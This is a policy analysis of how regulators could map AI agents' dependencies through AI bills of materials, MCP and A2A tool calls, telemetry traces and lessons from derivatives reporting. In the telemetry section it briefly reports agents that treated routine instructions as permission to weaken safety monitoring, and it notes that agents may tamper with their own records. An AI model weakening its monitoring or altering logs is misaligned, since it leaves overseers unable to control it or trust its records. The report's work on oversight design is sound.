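The group considered adding an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which it thought would help people judge the damage from a compromised system. It left the element out, noting that countries may handle the matter differently, for example through safety rules. A supervisor comparing two of these lists might therefore be unable to tell an agent that pays claims from one that only drafts letters.

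The guidance states that its elements are not mandatory and create no legal requirements or standards, although *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, calls them "minimum requirements". All three specialists interviewed for CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* welcomed the guidance. One of them, Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, thinks even "minimum" is the wrong word for a list of data that could be useful. Dmitry Raidman said the guidance covered 80 to 90% of what was needed but didn't deal properly with what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein worried about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Raidman and Bardenstein have both built tools that generate such lists, so they know the difficulties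 and would also gain from wider use.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 guidance says what to record but doesn't choose a file format. Two formats dominate. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and began mainly as a way to keep track of software licences. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Both can now describe AI:

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| AI support since | Version 3.0 (2024) | Version 1.5 (2023) |
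| How it describes a model | Separate sets of fields for AI and for datasets | A model component with a "model card" describing its use and limits |
| Outside services | General links between items | A dedicated entry with provider, address and direction of data |
| Autonomy | A field for whether the system can act without a person | No dedicated field in version 1.5 |
| Gaps | Can mark a set of links as incomplete | Can mark a set of components or links as incomplete |

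CycloneDX looks like the better fit for agents, because most of what an agent relies on is a service on someone else's computer, not a file inside a product. SPDX, though, has the autonomy field that the G7 left out. A regulator could accept either format as long as it specified which fields to fill in and how to translate between the two formats. If it left those decisions to firms, it would get valid files that it couldn't combine.

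### The insurer's agent

The insurer's list for its claims agent might include these entries:

| What a supervisor wants to know | The insurer's entry | Can the insurer state it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| System name and version | Claims agent 3.4 | Yes |
| System components | M2, policy database, payment software | Yes |
| Model version | M2-a | Yes, if M2's provider sells fixed versions |
| Model hash | Unknown | No: only M2's provider has the file |
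| System data flow | Sends photos of damage to the repair-estimate tool and receives a price | Yes for approved tools; no for tools the agent finds during a task |
| Model behind the repair-estimate tool | Unknown | Only if the tool's operator discloses it |
| Tools, agents and back-up models used for one claim | No entry | No: this depends on what happens during the claim |

The last two rows have no G7 element of their own. The insurer could ask the tool's operator about M1 and copy the answer into its list, but the copy would go out of date as soon as the operator changed models. It would be better if the operator published its own list, with M1 under system components, and the insurer's list pointed to it. Both formats allow this. A search for M1 would then find the tool and, through the tool, the insurer. V could do the same for its 200 retailers, and the retailers wouldn't need to know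 anything about AI models.

The G7's timestamps give only the most recent update, so the operator has to issue a new list at every change, and someone has to keep the old ones. But even with a complete set, an investigator would learn only which tools the agent could have used for a claim, not which ones it used.

### Should regulators require it?

The argument for a mandate is that the people who have the information gain little by sharing it. The tool's operator knows that the tool uses M1 and could write this down in a few minutes. Its customers can't find out by themselves, and a small insurer has little power to make the operator tell it. A legal duty would also give the makers of SBOM software a reason to agree on formats, which they haven't done voluntarily despite having had years to do so. The record so far isn't a fair test of a mandate, because in 2021 almost nobody had to produce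 an SBOM, and by October 2026 the European duty to produce one had not begun.

The opposing argument is that mandates make firms produce lists without learning what is in their software. A vendor can generate the file with a free tool and never open it. Its customer can collect the file, mark the requirement as met and store it where the people handling an emergency don't look. The G7 group itself warns that the lists are not enough unless firms connect them to the tools that search for flaws. AI lists could easily be worse, since much of their content is prose about training and intended use that no program can check against a security notice.

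The opponents are probably right to reject a mandate for all 50 elements. But a much shorter mandate, covering the model, its version, who runs it and the outside services a system may call, would be worth having if regulators also checked that firms could use the information. A supervisor could name one model version without warning and ask every firm to report by the end of the next day which of its systems rely on it. Comparing the replies with the vendors' own lists would show which firms keep a working inventory rather than just a document on file.

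## How can regulators see dependencies that agents choose while running?

A bill of materials can list every tool the insurer built into its claims agent, but the agent may find and call others while processing a claim. The insurer can learn of these dependencies only by recording the calls as they happen. Many agents already produce such records, which developers use to find bugs. Regulators could use them to map some of these dependencies.

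### How an agent finds a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between an agent and a tool server. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP developer kits passed 400 million by July, four times the number at the start of the year.

Suppose the insurer's agent has photos of a dented car and needs a price. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the call works like this:

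1. The agent's software asks a tool server what it offers, with a request named tools/list.
2. The server returns its current tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs, and usually a description in plain language. One might be estimate_repair, "prices vehicle damage from photos".
3. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool.
4. The software sends a tools/call request with the tool's name and the photos, and the server returns a price.

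Because the model makes the choice in step 3, two similar claims can lead to different calls. The list in step 2 can also change at any time, and a server may show different tools to callers with different permissions. If the insurer copied the list into its bill of materials in January, the copy could be wrong by March even if the insurer changed nothing.

A useful record of an agent's tool calls needs the server's address, because tool names don't reliably identify what the agent called. A tool name only has to be unique within one server, so two companies can each offer a tool called "search", and the servers' own names may clash too.

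MCP has no built-in way to find new servers. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody normally gives the agent the servers' addresses in advance, although a separate public registry exists. An insurer that fixed the servers and approved each tool could therefore declare most of its agent's direct links before deployment, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

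### How an agent finds another agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. Each agent publishes a card, a small file at a fixed place on its company's website that gives its skills and how to contact it. If a claim includes a Polish police report, the insurer's agent can read a translation company's card, send the report and wait for the translation.

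*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the insurer's agent sees neither the translation agent's tools nor its model. This protects trade secrets and lets the translation company change models freely, but it also prevents the insurer from recording what the translation agent depends on. Ghumare's sample card identifies the provider by name and web address, without an LEI.

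An agent can also search for help among companies it has never dealt with. Jimenez and colleagues describe a search in which the first tool or agent points to others, and the searching agent follows those references as it works. Directories that support this kind of search already exist. AGNTCY (2026), a project that builds infrastructure for agents, describes a catalogue that can list both MCP servers and A2A agents, with a search service that works across registries.

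In finance, agents that choose suppliers while running could create long chains of small purchases. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys market data from a second agent and an analysis from a third, then pays another service to execute the trade. Each supplier may rely on its own model and cloud company, and the firm running the first agent might have chosen none of them in advance.

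Reading an agent's source code can only narrow down the dependencies the agent might choose. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, built a program that extracts dependencies from agents' code and ran it on 5,399 agent programs. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email. The program can show that an email is possible, but not whether the agents will search, hand over or send anything. The program found more dependencies than existing tools, but it needs the source code, which the insurer may not have if it bought its agent.

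### Declared, permitted and observed links

To compare the insurer's paperwork with its agent's behaviour, a supervisor needs three sets of links: the declared set, D, which the insurer has written down; the permitted set, P, which its rules allow; and the observed set, O, which appears in its records of calls.

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 claims in March:

| Claims agent's link to | Declared? | Permitted? | Calls observed |
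|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | Yes | Yes | 10,000 |
| Policy database | Yes | Yes | 2,000 |
| Payment software | Yes | Yes | 1,200 |
| Repair-estimate tool | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Back-up model M3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Weather records | No | Yes | 150 |
| Translation agent | No | Yes | 90 |
| Vehicle-history service | No | Yes | 0 |
| Parts-price website | No | No | 20 |

Writing |X| for the number of links in a set, the supervisor can calculate:

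- **Declared share of observed links:** |D ∩ O| ÷ |O| = 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. The symbol ∩ means links in both sets.
- **Unused share of declared links:** |D − O| ÷ |D| = 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The minus sign means links in the first set but not the second.
- **Unpermitted share of observed links:** |O − P| ÷ |O| = 1 ÷ 7, or 14%.

An unused link isn't necessarily a mistake, since the insurer hopes never to need M3. An unpermitted link is worth asking the insurer about, because the agent might have reached the parts-price website through a general web browser that nobody had restricted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this gap between a firm's stated policy and the controls that apply when its agent makes a request. A valid access token proves that a request came from a known system, but not that the request suited the task.

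Counting calls instead of links would raise the insurer's figure from 57% to 98%. Declared links account for 13,240 of the 13,500 calls because the agent calls M2 so often. The link-based figure is better for finding hidden dependencies.

Even a declared share of 100% would not reveal the insurer's dependence on M1, because that link starts at the repair-estimate tool. The insurer could also easily game the measure, since recording only calls to suppliers it had declared would give it a declared share of 100%.

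### Has anybody measured the gap?

There appears to be no published figure for what share of the links used by working agents had been declared by their firms. The closest studies measure related gaps.

*AgentBound* (2025) compared automatically generated lists of the permissions that 48 MCP servers needed with lists that people had written. The two agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96%. Several of the 17 capabilities on each list were rare, so some of this agreement must be on capabilities that a server did not need. Both lists also describe what a server needs, not what it did in use.

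*My Credentials, Please* (2026) comes closer by running the tools. It plants fake credentials on test machines, then checks whether the file tools on public MCP servers reach data outside their declared operation. This can reveal a tool that does more than its description suggests, but not which companies' services a business agent relies on. Takashita's *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined one coding agent and found that only 30% of its tools were visible at the start of a session.

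Bills of materials haven't closed the gap either. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) found that current frameworks rely almost entirely on static declarations, and suggested monitoring running systems for departures from them. A regulator could get a first estimate fairly cheaply by asking a dozen firms to compare one month of agent logs with their supplier registers. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the 57% guess is too high or too low.

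### From a trace to a map

Telemetry is data that software emits about its own operation while it runs. A trace covers one job, such as processing a claim, and is made up of spans, which each record one step. A span has a start time, an end time and usually the number of the step that caused it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for what goes into these records. Its conventions for generative AI include "chat" for a call to a model, "execute_tool" for a tool call and "invoke_agent" for a call to an agent. A simplified trace of one claim might look like this:

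| Span | Caused by | Recorded by | Operation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Insurer | invoke_agent | Claims agent |
| 2 | 1 | Insurer | chat | M2-a |
| 3 | 1 | Insurer | execute_tool | Repair-estimate tool |
| 4 | 3 | Tool's operator | chat | M1-b |
| 5 | 1 | Insurer | execute_tool | Payment software |

A program can turn the trace into links in four steps:

1. For each span, use the "caused by" column to find who made the call. Span 3 caused span 4, so the repair-estimate tool called M1-b.
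2. Write a link from the caller to the target. This trace gives four: the claims agent to M2-a, to the repair-estimate tool and to the payment software, and the tool to M1-b.
3. Replace each company's own names with shared codes, such as the LEI for a company and the exact snapshot name for a model.
4. Merge repeated links into one entry, with the dates of the first and latest calls.

A search for M1-b now leads to the tool, and from there to the insurer.

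The third step depends on which fields the record contains and whether they are accurate. For calls to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires the type of operation and the AI provider's name. It only recommends recording the server's address and the model that answered, which are more important for a map. According to the conventions, the provider's name may also be wrong, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software may be unable to identify the actual provider. If an agent's name is missing, Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, notes that its display labels the agent "Unknown".

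### Where the trace breaks

Span 4 joins the insurer's trace only if the tool's operator knows which step caused it. The insurer's agent therefore has to send a trace code with its request, and the operator has to keep it. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives an example:

00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The first two digits give the version of the format. The 32 characters after them identify the whole job, and the next 16 identify the step that made the call. The final 01 means the sender has recorded this trace.

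| | Operator keeps the code | Operator starts a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's record | Job 4bf9…: called the repair-estimate tool | Job 4bf9…: called the repair-estimate tool |
| Operator's record | Job 4bf9…: called M1-b | Job 81c0…: called M1-b |
| What a supervisor with both records can show | This claim used M1-b | The tool called M1-b for somebody |

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets standard names for the fields that carry the code identifying a trace. With these names, one trace can follow a call from the agent's software through the tool server to whatever that server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In practice, the single trace appears only if the companies running the agent and the tool send their records to the same place, or if somebody collects both sets and joins them. The tool's operator has little reason to help, because customers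 could see from its records which model it resells.

The code is more likely to be lost in a longer chain. If four out of five companies pass it on, and a call crosses three companies in turn, the chance that all three pass it on is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A bank can make all its own systems pass on the code, and a payment network could require it in its rules, but no one can require it of every tool on the internet.

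A supervisor can often map dependencies without the shared trace code, by joining the insurer's bill of materials to one that the tool's operator publishes. If the tool switches between models, an investigator needs the code to find out which one priced a particular car.

Even a complete set of codes doesn't capture every link. *PACE* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, builds a graph of dependencies as an agent runs. According to its documentation, the graph can miss, among other things, outside calls that a tool makes internally and data that a tool reads without declaring it. The repair-estimate tool's call to M1 is one such outside call, and it could be missed unless the tool's operator records it.

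### Telemetry as evidence

Developers collect telemetry to fix their own software, and an incomplete record is often good enough for that. A supervisor would rely on the telemetry to show that something did not happen, which is much harder.

Firms often save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Suppose the insurer keeps the traces for one claim in a hundred, chosen at random. The chance that a tool used in *k* claims appears at least once is 1 − 0.99^*k*. For the repair-estimate tool, which the agent used in 40 claims in March, the chance is 33%. The insurer would probably have no record that month of its only path to M1, while M2, which the agent used for every claim, would almost certainly appear. A better rule would keep the first call to each address every day and sample the rest. Under OpenTelemetry's existing conventions, software should supply the server's address, if it has one,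 in time for the sampling decision.

Swaps reporting also had the problem of different formats, but it may be easier to fix for agents because most of the industry is converging on one project, OpenTelemetry. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers to stop adopting MCP's own logging feature and suggests OpenTelemetry instead. But OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are still under development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June and had no official release there by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, and one change replaced the field for the provider's name. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of older recording software not to switch formats by default, so old and new names will coexist for some time. A regulator would have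 to pick one version and publish a translation table for the others.

Firms often delete detailed traces within weeks because storing them is expensive and old bugs seldom matter. If a supervisor learned in June about the faulty M1 update of early March, the traces might already be gone. The merged links are much cheaper to keep. The insurer's 13,500 calls in March merge into seven entries, which it could store for years.

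Prompts and answers can contain medical details or trade secrets, but a dependency map doesn't need to include them. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave them out unless a firm opts in. This limits what an investigator can learn, because the record would show that the agent asked for a repair estimate but not that the price had a misplaced decimal comma.

The hardest weakness to fix is that the supervised firm controls the records. It can turn off recording for an embarrassing tool or forget to turn it on for a new one, and a supervisor can't tell from the gap which happened. The agent may also be able to interfere. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. An agent should therefore have no access to the system that stores its records, and somebody should compare those records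 with a source that neither the agent nor the firm controls.

### Where to collect the records

The insurer's own software is the obvious place to collect data on an agent's dependencies, but a gateway, a network checkpoint that the agent's outgoing requests pass through, can also collect it. A model provider, or a cloud company that resells its models, also has records of the calls it answers.

| Link | Insurer's telemetry | Insurer's gateway | Company serving M1 |
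|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent → M2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claims agent → repair-estimate tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claims agent → a tool on the same machine | Yes | No | No |
| Repair-estimate tool → M1 | Only if the operator shares its records | No | Yes, as a call from the operator's account |

The insurer's telemetry covers the most links and gives the most detail, including which version of the agent made each call. However, it depends on every developer setting it up correctly.

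A gateway needs less cooperation from developers, since one team can run it for all the firm's agents. The latest version of MCP makes logging easier by requiring requests over the network to show the type of operation and the tool's name in a header. The gateway can log these without reading the customer's data, and servers reject requests whose header and contents disagree. But the gateway misses tools that run on the agent's own machine. It also misses any call that goes around it, so the firm has to block other routes to the internet. Buying the gateway from an outside company would give the supervisor a more independent record. If hundreds of firms chose the same company, though, that company would become a shared dependency, and the map would have to include it.

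The model provider knows best which snapshot answered each call, and its records cover thousands of customers. It can often see which tools the model requested, because tool requests are part of the model's output, but it may not know which company's server then received the request. It sees only its own customers, which include the tool's operator but not the insurer, and it has no record of calls to downloaded copies of the model.

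The gateway is probably the best place to start a dependency map, because it records the addresses that telemetry often leaves out and the agent has less opportunity to tamper with it. The firm can add telemetry for local tools and model versions. The provider's records are most useful as a check, and a bill may be enough. If the insurer's gateway counted 10,000 calls to M2 in March but M2's provider charged for 12,500, a fifth of the calls took a route that the gateway doesn't cover.

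## Should one side or both sides of an interaction report it?

When the insurer's agent calls the repair-estimate tool, the insurer and the tool's operator could both report the call, or one could report it for both. Two reports cost more than one, but the second can expose mistakes and omissions in the first. Derivatives regulators have tried both arrangements.

In the US, a fixed order of priority decides which party reports a swap, and it is typically the dealer, as Hinko and White explain in *Clearing the Hurdles to Meaningful Trade Reporting*. A manufacturer that trades with a dealer files nothing. The CFTC requires dealers to check the repository's copy of their open swaps against their own books about once a month. This catches errors introduced between the books and the repository, but not a mistake in the books themselves or a swap the dealer never recorded.

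In the EU, both parties to a trade report it, and each can choose its own repository. Someone then has to find the two matching reports among tens of millions of others.

### The unique trade identifier

The two reports should carry the same unique trade identifier, a code of up to 52 characters. It starts with the LEI of the company that created it, followed by up to 32 characters that the company hasn't used before. In simplified form, EU rules settle who creates the code like this:

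1. If the trade goes through a clearing house, the clearing house creates it.
2. If the parties trade on an exchange or similar platform without clearing, the platform creates it.
3. Otherwise the parties can agree who does it. If the French bank and the Dutch manufacturer from the earlier example can't agree, the bank creates it, because it is the financial firm.

The bank must send the code to the manufacturer by 10 a.m. UTC on the next working day, the same day that both reports are due.

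The repositories first pair reports that have the same trade identifier and the same two companies. They then match each pair by comparing other details, such as the notional amount and the end date. If the manufacturer makes up its own trade identifier, pairing fails, and a supervisor who adds up the reports may count one swap as two.

### The EU's record

ESMA released its first official matching rate after Risk.net filed a freedom of information request. Only 40% of swap reports matched, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. It is unclear how many fields this figure covered, and it may have been a pairing rate. Reports must pair before they can match, and ESMA's later figures put the pairing rate alone at still only about 40% at the start of 2020.

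The table lists the later figures in order. They come from ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report* for 2020, Cappitech for the period after Brexit, and ESMA's reports of April 2025 and May 2026.

| Date | Result | What it measures | Fields compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2020 | About 40% paired | Pairing | 3 |
| End of 2020 | 53% paired | Pairing | 3 |
| After Brexit | About 60% paired | Pairing | 3 |
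| May 2024 | 33.9% discrepancy | Number of open trades each side reports | None |
| December 2024 | 20.5% discrepancy | Number of open trades each side reports | None |
| Mid-2024 | About 70% paired | Pairing | 3 |
| End of 2025 | About 88–90% paired | Pairing | 3 |

The improvement after Brexit came partly from a change in who was reporting, since the departing UK firms had reported about half of all open contracts. The gains since mid-2024 are more convincing, because they followed the reform of the reporting format and a campaign to make firms correct their data.

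The two discrepancy figures are based only on how many contracts each firm reports having with the other. If one firm reports 1,000 and the other reports one, the discrepancy is 999. Two firms that each report 1,000 contracts show no discrepancy, even if they have no identifiers in common. The 20.5% figure is therefore not the share of trades without a shared identifier, although Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* (2025) treats it that way.

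ESMA does not appear to have published a rate for full matching of derivatives since the 2024 reform. When asked some years earlier for pairing and matching rates, it pointed to its published pairing rates and said it had no internal document with the rest, according to *SFTR pairing and matching rates*, a published exchange of letters. EU firms also report securities loans and similar deals from both sides, and the figures for these suggest that matching is much harder than pairing. Cappitech's *SFTR ESMA Review shows data quality matches that of EMIR* puts the share of these reports that paired at the end of 2021 at over 60%. ESMA put the matching rate that year at around 40% for the loan data and 30% for the collateral.

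### Why so few reports agree

Small errors add up quickly when a repository compares many fields. Suppose it compares 20, and each firm gets each field right 98% of the time. For the two reports to agree in full, 40 entries have to be right:

0.98^40 = 0.45

So only about 45% of pairs agree in full, even though each firm gets just one entry in fifty wrong. (This ignores the rare case in which both firms make the same mistake.) With five fields, 82% would agree in full.

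The same arithmetic suggests that careless typing was not the main cause of the EU's pairing problem. Pairing requires both sides to fill in only three fields correctly, or six entries in total. If each entry had a 98% chance of being correct, 89% of reports should have paired in 2020, but only 53% did. Random slips would explain that rate only if firms got one entry in ten wrong, including their own names.

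EACH, which represents European clearing houses, told ESMA that most mismatches come from firms interpreting the rules differently. These differences make the same pairs fail every day, even when staff are careful. For example, repositories compare the name of an index, which firms type in their own words. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) now lists that field as one to leave out of the comparison. A reporting system for agents should avoid such mismatches from the start by comparing only a few fields and using codes in all of them.

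### Estimating what nobody reported

Two-sided reporting can reveal missing reports, because a regulator can compare what each side reported. For 2020, ESMA looked for cases where one firm reported open contracts with another, but the other reported none with it. On a given day, these cases covered 3.2 to 3.7 million contracts, or 8–9% of those that should have had two reports. Some had innocent explanations, such as a firm reporting more than the law required.

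A regulator can also estimate how many interactions neither side reported, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. They tag some fish, put them back in the lake and see what share of the next catch has tags. Suppose callers report 900 interactions, receivers report 800, and 720 of these pair up:

1. Callers reported 720 of the receivers' 800 interactions, or 90%.
2. If callers also reported 90% of all interactions, the total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000.
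3. Together, the two sides reported 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different interactions, so about 20 went unreported by both.

If the assumption in step 2 holds, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about ten in either direction. The assumption fails when the same parties are missing from both counts. For example, if another 500 calls occur between agents and tools whose operators never report, none of the three numbers change, so the estimate stays at 1,000 when the true total is 1,500.

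The estimate can also be too low when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose large firms make 800 calls to each other and report 95% of them on each side, while small firms make 200 calls to each other and report 20% on each side. Callers and receivers each report 800 calls in total, and 730 calls appear in both sets of reports, so the estimate is 877 instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right total, but a regulator cannot do this for a group it doesn't know about.

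Bad pairing, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If faulty codes keep 120 of the 720 pairs from matching, the formula gives 900 × 800 ÷ 600 = 1,200. The regulator would then look for about 100 unreported interactions when there are only 20. At the EU's 2020 pairing rates, the method would have been useless.

### Pairing an agent's calls

An agent can make hundreds of calls a minute, so the two sides can't negotiate who creates each code. The caller should create it, because the caller acts first and can send the code with its request. Some agents already send trace codes, which could be used for this if each call also had its own number. If a request arrives without a code, the receiver can create one and return it with the answer. Both sides would then report the code and the two companies' LEIs, the same three fields as for a swap.

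Without a shared code, a regulator would have to match calls by time, and computer clocks are not perfectly synchronized. If a tool receives 100 calls a second and the clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, each of the insurer's calls could match about 400 of the calls the tool received. A shared code solves most of this matching problem. But a call that leaves the insurer just before midnight on 31 March may reach the tool on 1 April, so a regulator checking March's reports should also search the first few minutes of April.

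Retries are harder. Suppose the insurer's agent asks for a repair estimate, the connection drops before the answer arrives, and the agent asks again. The insurer may record one successful call and the operator two. Firms reporting derivatives have a similar problem when one reports every trade and the other reports only the combined position. For agents, both sides should report every attempt, using the same code for each plus an attempt number. The insurer also needs a way to record that it got no answer, because a request that never reached the tool will have no second report.

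Some calls can have only one report. A private person whose agent rebooks a flight from her laptop will not file a report, so only the airline can report the call. If the repair-estimate tool is in a country with no reporting duty, only the insurer can. ESMA excludes contracts with firms outside the European Economic Area from its pairing rates for the same reason. The map needs to mark these calls as having one expected report, or an airline with many private customers will wrongly appear to be bad at reporting. The estimate of unreported calls must also exclude them, so a regulator could not use it to check for unreported calls to foreign tools.

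### Provider, deployer or both?

In this comparison, the deployer's agent makes the call and the provider answers it, whether with a model, a tool or another agent.

| | Provider only | Deployer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low where a few large companies answer most calls | Higher: every firm with an agent reports | Highest: twice the reports, and staff to resolve differences |
| Calls from private users | Covered | Missing | Covered by the provider |
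| Calls to a provider abroad | Missing | Covered | Covered by the deployer |
| Downloaded models on a firm's own machines | Missing | Covered | Covered by the deployer |
| Error detection | Cannot reveal calls the provider leaves out | Cannot reveal calls the deployer leaves out | Reveals disagreements, but not who is wrong |

ESMA lists two-sided reporting among the three biggest causes of cost in EU transaction reporting, and for non-financial companies it is the biggest. Firms told ESMA that the main expense was comparing the reports and resolving the differences, rather than filing them. When the two firms are in different countries, both national authorities may have to get involved in a disagreement, because neither can tell in advance which firm made the mistake.

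ESMA wants banks and other financial firms to report for both sides when they trade with a non-financial company, extending a rule that already covers smaller companies. Non-financial companies are about 55% of the firms that must report but account for less than 10% of trades, so the change would relieve many firms of reporting while affecting little of the data. For trades between two financial firms, ESMA would settle the details during a wider redesign of EU reporting, which could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

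ESMA rejected a full move to one-sided reporting because authorities would lose an independent source. But its own proposal would remove much of that independence for trades with non-financial companies. If the bank fills in both reports and gets the end date wrong, the reports will match because both contain the same error. ESMA would still separately require the two firms to compare their contracts for risk management. That comparison might catch the error, but it wouldn't appear in the repository.

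The second report would verify less for agents than it does for swaps. The bank and the manufacturer both know the terms of their swap, but the insurer's report can't confirm which model the repair-estimate tool uses, and only a report from M1's provider could.

Full two-sided reporting therefore doesn't seem worth the effort for agents. It would be better for the deployer to report by default, since its agent creates the code and its gateway already logs the call. If the deployer is a private user or a small firm like the retailer, the provider should report instead. This is close to the American order of priority and, like that system, needs another way to find missing reports.

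A regulator can get a second source without making everyone report twice. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022) describes how ESMA compared more than 20 million records from 11 large financial firms with what three repositories had stored. The records covered two days in November 2020. In eight of the 11 comparisons, ESMA found over 99% of the firm's records in the repository. The other three had lower rates mainly because firms had sent ESMA records from outside the requested period. The check showed that the repositories were storing nearly everything they received, so most of the bad data must have come from the firms.

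A similar check on agents could use the interaction codes. If the codes are random and use the digits 0–9 and letters a–f, about one in 256 ends in any given pair of characters. At the end of each month, the regulator could announce a pair, such as "7c", and ask both sides for every call whose code ends in it, so that both supply records of the same calls. Because the announcement comes afterwards, a firm can't choose its codes to avoid the sample. The insurer would have to produce records of only about 53 of its 13,500 calls in March. Across thousands of firms, these samples would be enough to measure how well callers and receivers report, but they would usually miss a link as rare as the insurer's 40 calls to the repair-estimate tool.

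## Should regulators collect every interaction or only totals?

After deciding who reports, a regulator has to decide how much they should send. The insurer could send a record of each of the 13,500 calls its claims agent made in March, or report in a single line that all its model calls went to M2's provider. The US has tried the first approach with its Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in shares and options.

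### The flash crash and Rule 613

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC took nearly five months to publish a full account. FINRA (2026), the industry body that oversees US brokers, recalled in a letter to the SEC that the two regulators' records were not good enough to rebuild the exchanges' lists of waiting orders.

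FINRA ran the main audit trail for shares at the time. It covered orders that brokers handled, but not exchange activity or options. To follow an order onto an exchange, FINRA needed a separate agreement with that exchange and then had to convert the exchange's records into a usable format.

The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. In July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run the system together.

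Even a complete CAT would have missed part of the flash crash. The official account traced the fall partly to one very large sale of stock index futures, which the CAT doesn't cover because the CFTC regulates them. In practice, a regulator that sets out to collect every interaction can collect only those within its jurisdiction.

### Linking the events of one order

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange finds sellers for 600 shares and cancels the rest. In simplified form, the CAT receives seven reports:

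| Event | Reported by | Codes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer places the order | Broker | B-17 |
| Broker sends it on | Broker | B-17, R-5 |
| Second firm receives it | Second firm | R-5, S-88 |
| Second firm sends it on | Second firm | S-88, R-9 |
| Exchange receives it | Exchange | R-9, X-301 |
| Exchange fills 600 shares | Exchange | X-301 |
| Exchange cancels 400 shares | Exchange | X-301 |

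Each report shares a code with the next, so a program can start at B-17 and follow the codes to X-301. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain". The CAT then assigns one code to all seven events. If the second firm mistypes R-5, the chain breaks in two, and an investigator who starts from the customer's order never reaches the trade.

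The linked data isn't available immediately. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and the CAT returns any errors to them by noon. Regulators get the raw data by the following morning, but the corrected and linked version isn't due until the sixth day.

The plan for the CAT originally allowed an error rate of up to 5%. If errors occurred at random at that rate, all seven reports in the example would be correct only 70% of the time (0.95^7). In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. Its staff had also found that letting firms submit data in several formats made the data harder to process and interpret. The CFTC had the same problem with its first swaps reports in 2013.

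### Fourteen years and ten times the data

The SEC approved the plan for the CAT in November 2016, and brokers started reporting in phases in 2020. On 15 July 2024, 14 years after the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was complete.

The table compares the 2016 forecasts with what happened. The building costs come from *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, and the other figures come from the SEC's concept release.

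| | 2016 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building the CAT | $37.5–65 million | $518 million |
| Running it for a year | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025; $156 million in the budget for 2026 |
| Records in a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

Running costs per record look lower than forecast. The forecast works out at about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume comes to about $1.60. This rough comparison suggests that the forecasters mainly misjudged how much data there would be. Options quotes were a large part of the growth, rising from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

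The budget has since fallen by 37%, largely because the CAT now does less with its data. It processes and stores market makers' options quotes more cheaply, moves raw data to cheaper storage after 15 days, and has looser deadlines for linking orders. The SEC and the exchanges could have made some of these choices at the start if they had asked which records investigators would need to search quickly.

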